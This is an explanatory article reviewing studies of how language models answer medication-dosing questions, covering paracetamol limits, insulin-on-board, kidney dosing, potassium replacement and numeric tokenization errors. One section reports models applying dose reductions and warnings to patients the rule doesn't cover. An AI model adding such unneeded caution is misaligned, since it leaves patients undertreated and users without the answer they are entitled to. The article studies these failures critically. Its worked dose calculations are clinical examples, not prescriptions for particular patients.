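Two people labelled all 230 questions according to US product labels, and they agreed on 222. A question is a "yes" if the dose is allowed under every reasonable reading (74 questions), a "no" if it is forbidden under every reasonable reading (114), and "ambiguous" otherwise (42). Most of the ambiguous questions lack a fact that could change the answer. "Can I take 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once?" is a "no" even though it omits the time of the last dose, because the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

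The labelling rules assume a healthy adult unless the question mentions an illness, so a model doesn't have to ask about the liver or kidneys.

Eight models answered each question five times, and each model was scored on its most common answer. The table shows the results when the models got the question and basic instructions but no help with the dosing rules. A false approval means telling a user that a dose is permitted when the dosing rules forbid it. The third column gives the share of the 114 forbidden doses that each model approved, and the last gives the share of the 42 ambiguous questions that it recognised as ambiguous.

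| Model | Correct | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

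These are poor scores. A program that always answered "no" would get 49.6%, the same as Llama-3-8B and more than Mistral-7B. Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model makes the most serious error, approving a forbidden dose. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 forbidden doses and Qwen2.5-14B approved 16.

GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of forbidden doses and correctly rejected only 48.2%. It classed the question as ambiguous in most of the remaining cases, so a low rate of false approvals doesn't mean that a model recognises forbidden doses. An "ambiguous" answer is much safer than a "yes", but it leaves people in doubt about doses that the label plainly rules out.

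Asking the same model again is a weak check. On average, 93.6% of GPT-5.6-terra's five answers to a question agreed, but its most common answer was right only 54.8% of the time. The models' stated confidence was also little help. GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 9.2 out of 10 when it was right and 8.6 when wrong.

Most of the models are small or old. The first six in the table date from 2024, and the five Qwen, Mistral and Llama models are small and anyone can download them. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra are from 2026, but the researchers ran them with reasoning turned off, and every model had to explain its decision in one or two sentences. The leading assistants of late 2026 can reason at length before they answer and would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

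### Two doses of 2,000 mg

One Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this with a confidence of 9 out of 10, on the grounds that the usual maximum is 4,000 mg a day and two doses of 2,000 mg stay within it.

The multiplication is right, but a dose has to pass three separate checks:

- Single dose: 2,000 mg is twice the limit of 1,000 mg, so it fails.
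- Time between doses: twice a day means about 12 hours if the doses are evenly spaced, and the labels require four to six, so it passes.
- Total in 24 hours: 4,000 mg just meets the general maximum, so it passes, although it would fail the 3,000 mg limit on the Extra Strength Tylenol label.

GPT-4o-mini checked only the last of these, against the higher limit. Yet when another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, the same model answered no and cited the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. The first user had written "4000mg a day" in the question, which may have steered the model towards the daily total.

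Conventional software can have the same gap. Kousar and colleagues also wrote a simple program that picked out the drug, dose and times from each question and compared them with the label. It checked the interval and the 24-hour total but not the size of a single dose. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, mainly because it couldn't work out the timing from everyday language, and it got 13 of them right.

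### Adding a checklist or the drug facts

The researchers then repeated the test with three kinds of help. The first was a one-sentence checklist covering the drug's strength, the proposed dose, earlier doses, the time elapsed, the 24-hour total and any missing information. The second was a sheet of drug facts with the dosing rules and warnings. The third was both together. The table gives the results for the two newest models.

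| Model | Help | Correct | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | None | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
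| GPT-5.6-terra | Drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The checklist made all eight models more cautious. The median model's false approvals fell by 9.2 percentage points, and its recognition of ambiguous questions rose by 25 points. Accuracy improved for four models and fell for the other four. GPT-5.4-mini became almost useless because it answered only 31 of the 188 unambiguous questions correctly, although it approved no forbidden dose and recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions.

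Supplying the drug facts raised the accuracy of all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, which is far less than the gain from supplying the formula on MedCalc-Bench. The rules for paracetamol are much better known than most clinical formulas, so the models probably had less to gain from reading them.

Six of the eight models also became worse at noticing missing information when they were given the drug fact sheet. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 29 of the 42 ambiguous questions without the sheet and 14 with it. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 14 to one. Kousar and colleagues didn't establish why. One plausible reason is that a model given a list of limits tends to compare them with the numbers in the question, and so overlooks a dose that the user never mentioned.

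Combining the two gave a better balance. The median model gained 3 points in accuracy and its false approvals fell by 6.1 points, while its recognition of ambiguous questions fell by only 2.4 points. Even so, GPT-5.6-terra approved about one forbidden dose in eight. A developer who gives an assistant a drug reference should therefore also tell it to look for missing facts, and measure both kinds of error.

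### Insulin that is still working

Leaving an earlier dose out of the calculation can be more dangerous with insulin. Rapid-acting insulin lowers glucose for several hours, and clinicians call the part of an earlier dose that has not yet acted "insulin-on-board".

Suppose a child's glucose is 300 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this child's glucose by 60. The dose needed to correct it appears to be:

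(300 − 120) ÷ 60 = 3 units

But the child also had 3 units two hours ago. If insulin acts evenly over four hours, 1.5 of those units are still to come and will lower the glucose by 90 without any further injection. The child therefore needs only another 1.5 units. If the parent gives the full 3, a total of 4.5 units will act:

300 − (4.5 × 60) = 30 mg/dL

A level below 70 is low, and a level of 30 can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Real insulin doesn't act so evenly, and a recent meal would push the glucose up, but the subtraction is still necessary. Many insulin pumps do it automatically, but a chatbot can't do it without information about the earlier dose.

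In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models warn about insulin still active from earlier doses. They wrote 120 messages in which a parent gives the current glucose of a child with type 1 diabetes, between 250 and 400 mg/dL, and asks what to do right away. Four more versions of each message added different statements about meals, insulin or the type of treatment, for 600 messages in total. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 600. The team also put 50 of the original messages to the ordinary chat versions of Claude and ChatGPT.

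A reply counted as a potential safety failure if it recommended giving insulin immediately without clearly warning about insulin that might already be active. A warning not to give another dose too soon afterwards didn't count as such a warning, because it protects the child only from the next injection. GPT-5.5 graded the replies, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human reviewer's on a sample of 200.

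On the basic messages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate, 34.2%. The chat version of Claude failed 58% of the time and the chat version of ChatGPT 98%. Recent models therefore still have this problem.

Extra context greatly changed the results. When messages mentioned that the child was on a basal-bolus regimen (long-acting insulin plus rapid-acting doses at meals), no model tested on the full set failed more than 38.3% of the time. When the parent mentioned a recent meal or dose of rapid-acting insulin, the models were less likely to recommend insulin immediately, and failures were very rare.

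When told about an earlier dose, the models evidently could take it into account, or at least hold off on recommending a dose. Too often, they didn't raise the possibility themselves, so the children most at risk are those whose parents forget to mention the last injection or don't realise that it matters.

The 98% failure rate doesn't mean that 98% of such parents would overdose a child. The messages were artificial, and Healey and colleagues didn't test what parents would do with the advice. Some children would also have had no active insulin, and many families have a care plan that limits how often they can give a correction. The researchers recommend that assistants for patients verify recent insulin before offering a correction dose. DTN-UK, a British diabetes technology network, goes further in its statement on large language models and advises that general chatbots cannot safely recommend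 insulin doses.

### Asking before answering

People seem willing to answer questions if they notice them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a version of Google's Gemini that asks for details. In an early trial, participants compared a version that answered immediately with one that first asked questions for several turns, and eight of ten preferred the one that asked questions first. A later version placed its questions inside long replies, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

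The final version showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. In a randomised comparison, 130 people used this assistant and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash for their own health questions. The new assistant asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, against 8% for the ordinary one, and participants rated it more helpful and better tailored to them. Conversations with it were somewhat longer, at 4.5 turns instead of 3.7. Participants had no clear preference about which assistant to use in future. The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether the advice became more accurate.

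Abbasian and colleagues measured accuracy with simulated patients. Before the model answered, a separate program worked out which fact was missing and asked for it. In one test, a fair proxy for dosing, the model has to decide whether a food is safe for someone whose health condition it doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly judged 42 of 186 unsafe foods safe when it answered directly, and six after the questions. GPT-5.5's errors on these foods fell from 22 to 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from five to 26, although it also forbade fewer safe foods. The extra facts apparently made Gemini less cautious, sometimes wrongly. The simulated patients also answered every question from a complete record, which real patients can't always do.

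Each question makes more work for the user, and someone who would otherwise send only one message may leave with nothing if the reply contains only questions. *First Ask Then Answer* (2025) proposes putting all the questions into a single checklist to shorten the exchange, but a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning may not want to fill in a form.

The labelling rule in DoseBench suggests asking only for facts that could change the answer, which keeps the list short. An assistant can immediately say no to someone who wants to take 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once. If someone wants another 500 mg, the assistant has to ask which product it is, when they took the last dose, how much they have taken in the past 24 hours and whether anything else they take contains paracetamol. A real assistant should also ask about liver disease, which DoseBench leaves out.

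An assistant can also give an answer with conditions the patient can check, as *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes. For Extra Strength Tylenol, the reply might be: "You can take two caplets if your last dose was at least six hours ago, you've had no more than four caplets in the past 24 hours, and you haven't taken anything else with paracetamol in it." A healthy adult gets a usable answer in one message. But the patient has to remember the doses and add them up, which is harder for someone ill or tired.

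Refusing to answer has its own risks. In the Pakistani survey, 94.5% of parents relied on previous experience for dosing information and 0.7% asked a doctor, so a parent whom an assistant turns away may guess. High glucose in a child with type 1 diabetes can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, and a bare refusal could delay treatment. A conditional answer isn't a good solution for insulin either, because it leaves the parent to do the subtraction. For insulin, the assistant should first ask when the child last had a dose and how much, recommend no dose until it has both answers, and tell the parent to follow the child's care plan or call the diabetes team.

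## Choosing the dosing rule for the patient

An assistant that has all the patient's details still has to choose the dosing rule that fits the patient. If it picks the wrong rule, correct arithmetic only makes the answer look more trustworthy. For a severe infection, an adult with healthy kidneys may get 2 g of the antibiotic cefepime every eight hours, or 6 g a day. The kidneys remove most of the drug, so in someone whose kidneys have stopped working, the same dose would build up and could cause confusion and seizures. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six assistants on difficult kidney cases, and Microsoft's Copilot twice recommended 4 to 6 g of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine.

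### How a clinician adjusts the dose

One of their cases is a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Her creatinine was 1.5 mg/dL yesterday and is 3.0 today. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, with the factor of 0.85 for women, gives a creatinine clearance of:

(140 − 25) × 60 ÷ (72 × 3.0) × 0.85 = 27 mL per minute

The woman has passed no urine for 24 hours, so her kidneys are clearing almost nothing, and she needs the cefepime dosing rule for a patient with almost no kidney function. Yesterday's creatinine gives a clearance of 54, and a hurried prescriber or an assistant might now look up the dose for a clearance of 27. That would be a mistake, because the equation works only when the creatinine level is steady, and creatinine takes days to build up after the kidneys fail. Her first dose may still be a full one, to bring the drug up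 to a working level quickly.

Dialysis complicates the choice because the machine removes drug as well as waste. How much it removes depends on the filter, on how tightly the drug binds to proteins in the blood, and above all on the flow of used fluid out of the machine. Another case is a two-year-old girl who weighs 10 kg and is on continuous dialysis. Her flow is 8,000 mL per hour for a standard adult body surface of 1.73 m², and her own surface is 0.3 m²:

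8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73 = 1,387 mL per hour

That is roughly the machine's clearance of a drug that passes freely through the filter. The girl still produces urine, so her kidneys remove some drug too, and the dose has to change if they stop. (The surface area in this case is doubtful. By the usual formula, a 10 kg child with a surface of 0.3 m² would be about 32 cm tall. A more typical 0.5 m² would put the machine's clearance at about 2,300 mL per hour.)

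Age matters partly because the kidneys are immature in newborns and weaken in old age. Severity matters because a dangerous infection calls for a higher level of antibiotic. Hambrick and colleagues specified a bacterium that stops growing at 8 mg of cefepime per litre of blood. They asked for doses that would keep the level above 8 mg/L all day and, as a stricter target, above 32 mg/L. With a continuous infusion, the stricter target takes four times as much drug and brings the patient closer to a toxic level.

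### Six assistants and three patients

The remaining case involved an 11-year-old boy on dialysis after a bone marrow transplant. Between July and September 2025, six investigators each entered all three cases into six assistants, mostly in their free versions. ChatGPT ran GPT-5, Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, and Perplexity, a search assistant, ran a model based on Llama 3.3. The paper lists the Claude model as "3.5 Sonnet 4", which mixes two version names. Copilot and OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that draws on medical literature, didn't disclose their models.

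The investigators were specialists in kidney disease, intensive care and pharmacology. Before they queried the assistants, they reviewed the literature and agreed on an answer to each case. They then compared each assistant's first reply with that answer, leaving aside any extra first dose:

- Concordant: the same dose, interval and infusion time.
- Partial: the same total daily dose, but a different interval or infusion time.
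- Discordant: a different total daily dose, or no recommendation at all.

The middle category exists because the timing of antibiotic doses matters. Taking 1 g every 12 hours gives the same daily total as taking 2 g once a day, but the single dose leaves a lower drug level at the end of the day. The team also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

| Assistant | Agreement with the experts' answer | Agreement with Lexicomp |
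|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% |

OpenEvidence did best, though it wrote no equations for how the body handles the drug. ChatGPT wrote such equations in 15 of its 18 replies and agreed with the experts half the time. The equations were nearly always suitable, but the recommended dose didn't always follow from them. For the two-year-old, Claude correctly worked out the machine's clearance, then recommended 320 to 400 mg of the antibiotic meropenem a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of her weight. It also misstated the hourly dose by a factor of ten.

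Claude didn't explain how it had reached that figure. If the machine were the only thing removing the drug, 320 to 400 mg a day would hold the level at about 10 to 12 mg/L, above even the stricter target of 8 mg/L for this bacterium. This simple check leaves out whatever the girl's own kidneys and the rest of her body remove.

Warnings were a poor guide to the quality of the dose. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 replies and ChatGPT in none, but Claude's answer still did not match the experts' answer about three times in ten. Almost every reply recommended measuring the drug in the patient's blood, which is good advice and could reveal a wrong dose after the patient has received it.

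OpenEvidence's lead is probably real, but the marking helped it because the experts based their reference answers on published studies, which OpenEvidence also searches. The same experts marked the replies. There were only three cases, all deliberately difficult, so the percentages may not apply to everyday kidney dosing.

### Older patients with long medicine lists

In everyday practice, kidney dosing mostly involves older people who take many drugs. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), by a team at Leipzig University, used the records of 100 patients leaving a geriatric hospital with an average of 11 medicines each. Researchers evaluate very few language models on real clinical data like these records, as Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*.

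In each prompt, the team listed the patient's drugs, doses and glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function close to creatinine clearance. They asked whether and how to adjust the doses, and requested sources. In October 2024, they put every prompt to GPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a research assistant, in both English and German. They repeated everything eight days later, for a total of 1,600 answers.

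A pharmacist scored each answer out of 21. An answer could earn up to four points each for completeness, giving references, the suitability of those references, the correctness of the dose recommendation and its precision, plus one point for suitable cautions. The pharmacist deducted points for irrelevant material, misused terms and poor wording. The best answer got 20 points (95.2%) and the worst got minus four.

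These weights make the totals hard to interpret. A complete answer with perfect doses and no references gets 13 points, the same as a complete answer with excellent references and no credit for its doses. The score therefore measures a reply's general quality, and two assistants with the same total could differ greatly in how safe their doses are.

Scores for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite fell as patients' kidney function worsened, but the correlations were weak (−0.22 to −0.36). The pharmacist's separate rating of possible harm rose more clearly, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48, though the average harm was mild. Scores were also generally lower for longer medicine lists, but the overall correlation was statistically significant only for Scite. Part of the fall with worsening kidney function may have occurred because 67 of the 100 patients had normal or slightly reduced function, and the right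 answer for most of their drugs was probably to change nothing. Only eight patients had severely reduced function and none had kidney failure, so the study provides little evidence about the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

Answers to English prompts scored up to 4.8% higher than answers to German ones, or about one point out of 21. Copilot's median was the same in both languages. For a German-speaking doctor, choosing Gemini over ChatGPT would have lowered the score much more than asking in German.

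The prompts left out the patient's weight, the reason for each drug and whether the kidney problem was new or long-standing. The team did this to keep the cases comparable and to imitate a quick query on a ward. Only one pharmacist marked the answers, and they knew which chatbot had written each one.

### The same question again

Hambrick and colleagues also measured how much an assistant's dose changed when the same person asked again. For each assistant, one investigator entered every case three times, using a new browser session each time. The researchers calculated variation as the difference between the highest and lowest daily doses, as a percentage of the lowest, so a range from 200 to 2,000 mg is a variation of 900%. The results ranged from 0% to 1,000%, where the highest dose was 11 times the lowest.

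The average was 50% for OpenEvidence, 108% for Claude, 126% for Copilot, 248% for Gemini, 263% for Perplexity and 469% for ChatGPT. Claude's figure excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose. Some disagreement is natural where experts accept a range of doses, but none of those ranges is as wide as elevenfold.

The Leipzig team called the answers highly reproducible, which seems to be the opposite conclusion, but they compared average scores, which can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Two different doses can also earn the same number of points. On the one item that scored the dose recommendation, Gemini's English answers for patients with 10 to 14 medicines differed by 16.9% between the two dates. The questions were also easier, and a model is more likely to give the same answer again when its training data contain one standard answer.

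Developers can reduce but not eliminate the variation by setting a model's "temperature" (which controls how random its word choice is) to zero. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four models which kidney-protecting drugs were missing from the treatment of 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. At temperature zero, Grok 4.1 Fast listed the same missing drug types across three identical queries in 89% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in slightly more than 80% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 60%. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to how providers batch requests and to tiny rounding differences in the computation.

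A clinician who gets 1 g from one query and 4 g from the next knows that neither answer is safe to use without checking. Three matching answers are much weaker evidence of a correct dose than a mismatch is of an error, because the models in DoseBench often repeated the same mistake.

### Potassium, with and without a guideline

If models make dosing errors because they lack the right rule, giving it to them should help. *Don’t stop the heart* tested this with potassium replacement, a routine hospital task in which a small overdose can cause a fatal heart rhythm. An earlier test for AI agents, MedAgentBench, had reduced the task to a single rule. For the 2026 study, a panel of clinicians wrote a set of dosing principles and 20 more realistic cases. GPT-5-chat answered each case three times with the principles and three times without. It had to give the target potassium level, the dose, the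 route, how often to repeat the blood test, and what else to do for the patient.

The guideline raised accuracy from 45% to 65% and reduced errors from 165 to 104. These figures are consistent with five marked answers in each of 60 runs, since 165 errors in 300 answers is 55%. The 65% is therefore the share of individual answers that were correct, and the model probably handled a smaller share of cases correctly from start to finish. It made the most errors on the dose and on the other treatment the patient needed.

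The possible harm was also less severe with the guideline. The model's stated confidence could not serve as a warning because it was high in every response, even though the model labelled about four in five cases highly complex.

The gain was smaller than the gain from supplying the formula on MedCalc-Bench. A potassium guideline leaves more to judgement than a formula that specifies exactly what to do with each number, because the right dose depends on the kidneys, the heart rhythm, other drugs and how fast the patient is losing potassium.

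Fifty-four clinicians reviewed the cases and agreed at least somewhat with the guideline's recommended management only 66.8% of the time. This is close to GPT-5-chat's 65%, but it doesn't show that the model was as good as a clinician, because the clinicians were judging an existing plan while the model was writing its own.

### Marking answers when experts disagree

Clinicians can reasonably disagree about when to give potassium. Until July 2025, an intensive care unit at Guy's and St Thomas' in London gave intravenous potassium to patients whose level was below 4.5 mmol/L. *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit* describes how the unit lowered that threshold to 3.6 after a trial called TIGHT K. Doctors there may still aim higher for a patient at risk of dangerous heart rhythms, in line with another trial, POTCAST. An assistant that recommended potassium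 for a patient at 4.0 would have followed the unit's standard threshold in June 2025 but not in August.

Experts can disagree even about whether a recommendation could kill. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025), seven intensive-care pharmacists reviewed the drug regimens that models from 2023 had written for seven patients. Three of GPT-4's regimens contained a recommendation that at least one pharmacist considered life-threatening, but only eight of the 21 reviews of those regimens reported such a danger.

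Yeh and colleagues show how much a disputed rule can change a score. ACE inhibitors and ARBs are blood-pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys. The 2024 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney organisation, recommends starting them in many patients with chronic kidney disease, but not once the GFR is below 15, where the evidence is limited. The team wrote 20 cases in this range and, to see what the models would do, counted the drug as missing in all of them. Grok recommended it in 17 cases, GPT-5.4 in 11, and Gemini and DeepSeek in two each.

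GPT-5.4 had recommended the drug for all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and none of the nine who were, a policy that many kidney specialists would defend. Gemini and DeepSeek mostly held back in both groups and often cited the risk of high potassium. The team then rescored the whole test in two other ways, and most of the gap between the models disappeared:

| Model | Missing drugs found, by the team's rule | Without the nine dialysis cases | Without all 20 disputed cases |
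|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 88.5% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 96.5% |

Hambrick and colleagues' results have the same problem. Claude's 18 replies tied for second place when marked against the experts' answer, but the same replies came second to last when marked against Lexicomp. Close agreement between markers doesn't solve the problem either. Two kidney specialists agreed perfectly on which missing drugs Yeh's models had found in a sample of cases, but both used the same answer key, so their agreement shows only that the key is easy to apply.

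A dosing test should separate settled cases from disputed ones. If the product label or guideline is clear, the test can mark an answer right or wrong. In disputed cases, several experts should each write down a dose before seeing anyone else's, and the test can accept any dose within the range they would defend. An assistant should also get credit for telling the user that practice varies.

One objection to accepting a wide range of doses is that it lets careless answers through. An assistant could recommend the lowest acceptable dose one day and the highest the next and pass both times, though no ward could work that way. Repeating each question and reporting the spread of doses would reveal this inconsistency. A hospital that plans to use an assistant could more simply grade it against the hospital's own current protocol.

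### Newer models

Most of the models in the Hambrick and Leipzig studies are now out of date, but tests from 2026 show that newer models still have the problem. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 50 invented kidney patients, each with 8 to 12 medicines and at least two hidden problems. The models had to find the problems without multiple-choice options. The rate of safety-critical omissions ranged from 22% to 48%. Together, the models detected only a third of the drug combinations that can raise potassium dangerously.

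Some models also invented rules, including maximum doses and guidelines that don't exist. The rate was 54% for DeepSeek R1 and zero for GPT-5.4. *RxEval* (2026), which had 16 models choose drugs, doses and routes for hospital patients, also found oversights and reasoning errors in leading models.

Assistants can also fail by applying a real rule to a patient it doesn't cover. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models with 467 questions. Some questions came in pairs that differed in one fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, that determined whether a safety rule applied. Average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on those that tested a changed fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best, answered both questions correctly in 48.3% of the pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so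 in 29.2%.

In one question, a 73-year-old man with back pain has a creatinine clearance of 52 mL per minute. Older adults should get a reduced dose of the painkiller tramadol if their clearance is below 30, so he doesn't need a reduction. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted his clearance and identified the correct option. It then reasoned that tramadol can build up in patients with kidney impairment, and changed its answer to reducing the dose.

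This was typical of the models, which were right 57.7% of the time when a changed fact made a rule apply and 37.1% when it made the rule stop applying. When they wrongly kept a warning, they had usually mentioned the changed fact. An unnecessary dose reduction can leave a patient in pain or, with an antibiotic, let an infection spread, even though it sounds cautious. The marking was strict, and a model that followed a more cautious reference than the one behind the question would also have lost the point. These factors probably explain some of the errors, but are unlikely to explain a drop this large in every group of models.

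These models all date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the leading ones of late 2026 may well do better.

### Assistants tied to a drug reference

Hambrick and colleagues suggest using language models to make trusted references easier to search, instead of asking them to devise doses. Such products now exist. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which publishes Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp), has added dosing answers drawn from that reference to UpToDate Expert AI, its assistant for US clinicians. The company says clinicians can ask dosing questions with confidence, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

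There is little independent evidence on specialised tools. Pharmacy Times (2026) searched the medical literature in July and found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on three medical benchmarks, according to Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). None of the benchmarks was specifically about dosing, and the comparison came before Wolters Kluwer added its dosing answers. A general model that reasons better may still give a worse dose than a weaker model that has found the right study.

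*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports the most encouraging result, from a system that left the decision to a pharmacist. A hospital connected Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to a database built from drug manufacturers' leaflets. With the system's help, pharmacists' accuracy in reviewing prescriptions rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and they took about half as long. These figures are for the pharmacists and the system together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the database.

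How much a written rule helps seems to depend on what it leaves the model to decide. Yeh and colleagues put exact thresholds for two types of kidney drug in the prompt, and all four models found at least 97% of the cases where one of the drugs was missing. GPT-5-chat had written principles for potassium but still got a third of its answers wrong.

An assistant that consults a dosing table also has to choose the right row for the patient. For the 25-year-old with a calculated clearance of 27, the table may well have one row that matches that number and another for patients whose kidneys have stopped working. The assistant can quote the first row accurately, with a genuine citation, and still give her too much. It should therefore state which row it used and which facts about the patient it based that choice on, so that a doctor who knows she has passed no urine since yesterday can see the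 mistake.

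## Doing the arithmetic and converting the units

One of the dialysis answers that Hambrick and colleagues collected contains a tenfold slip that is easy to work through. Claude recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for the girl who weighs 10 kg. To get the hourly rate per kilogram, divide the daily dose by 24 hours and then by her weight:

320 ÷ 24 ÷ 10 = 1.3 mg/kg per hour

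400 ÷ 24 ÷ 10 = 1.7 mg/kg per hour

Claude wrote 13 to 17. It may have misplaced the decimal point, but 320 ÷ 24 is 13.3 and 400 ÷ 24 is 16.7, which are the correct rates in mg per hour for the whole child. Claude may instead have forgotten to divide by her weight and still used the unit for the weight-adjusted rate.

The answer gave a daily dose that was too low and an hourly rate that was far too high. A nurse who set the pump from the hourly rate would give at least 3,120 mg a day, whereas the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg.

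### Numbers as tokens

Language models process a decimal point as a token like any other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) describes how two families of open models split decimals into tokens. Qwen3 mostly uses one token per character, so 8.75 and 87.5 consist of the same four tokens in a different order. Olmo 3 mainly groups digits in threes, so 8.75 becomes "8", "." and "75", and 87.5 becomes "87", "." and "5". No single token shows that 87.5 is ten times 8.75, so the model has to infer this from the position of the point.

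Carrying causes a different problem, because people add from right to left but a model writes from left to right. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) links this mismatch to mistakes in long sums. In 347 + 253 = 600, the first digit is 6 only because the units column produces a carry, which makes the tens column produce another. The model has to write the 6 before it has written the digit for either of those columns.

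*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models that do arithmetic have separate circuits for each digit position. In models that write one digit at a time, a main circuit predicts the next digit, and a smaller one may check for a carry from the column to its right. A model that checks only one column ahead will probably have trouble with 347 + 253, where the carry into the hundreds column starts two columns away, in the ones column.

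Token size also affects how much the model has to work out at once. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers. The best models that read and wrote single digits got every test sum right, while those that treated each number as one token averaged 85%. Just before each answer began, the researchers looked for its digits in the model's internal activity. Models that wrote single digits had worked out only the next digit, while models that wrote whole numbers had worked out all three. The single-digit models wrote the units digit first, which makes carrying easier for them than for an ordinary assistant.

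Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked much larger models, including GPT-5, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. The models sometimes carried wrongly in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, and sometimes misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one had shifted sideways. These two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

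Shifting one of the numbers by one place makes it ten times too large or too small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses single-digit tokens, typically shifted a number by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to shift it by three. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Doses rarely have more than four digits, so the error rates for long numbers don't apply to them.

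The direction in which a model groups digits also affects its accuracy. If it groups them from the left, it splits 2100 into 210 and 0, so in the sum 2100 + 350, the 210 appears to belong in the same columns as 350. Models do better with single digits or with groups that start from the right, according to research reviewed in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. A comma, as in 2,100, also marks groups from the right. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers.

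### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

To check a dose against a limit, a model has to compare decimals. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ranks 9.11 above 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. By the same reasoning, 0.15 mg would be more than 0.2 mg. Qwen tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so tokenization can't fully explain the mistake.

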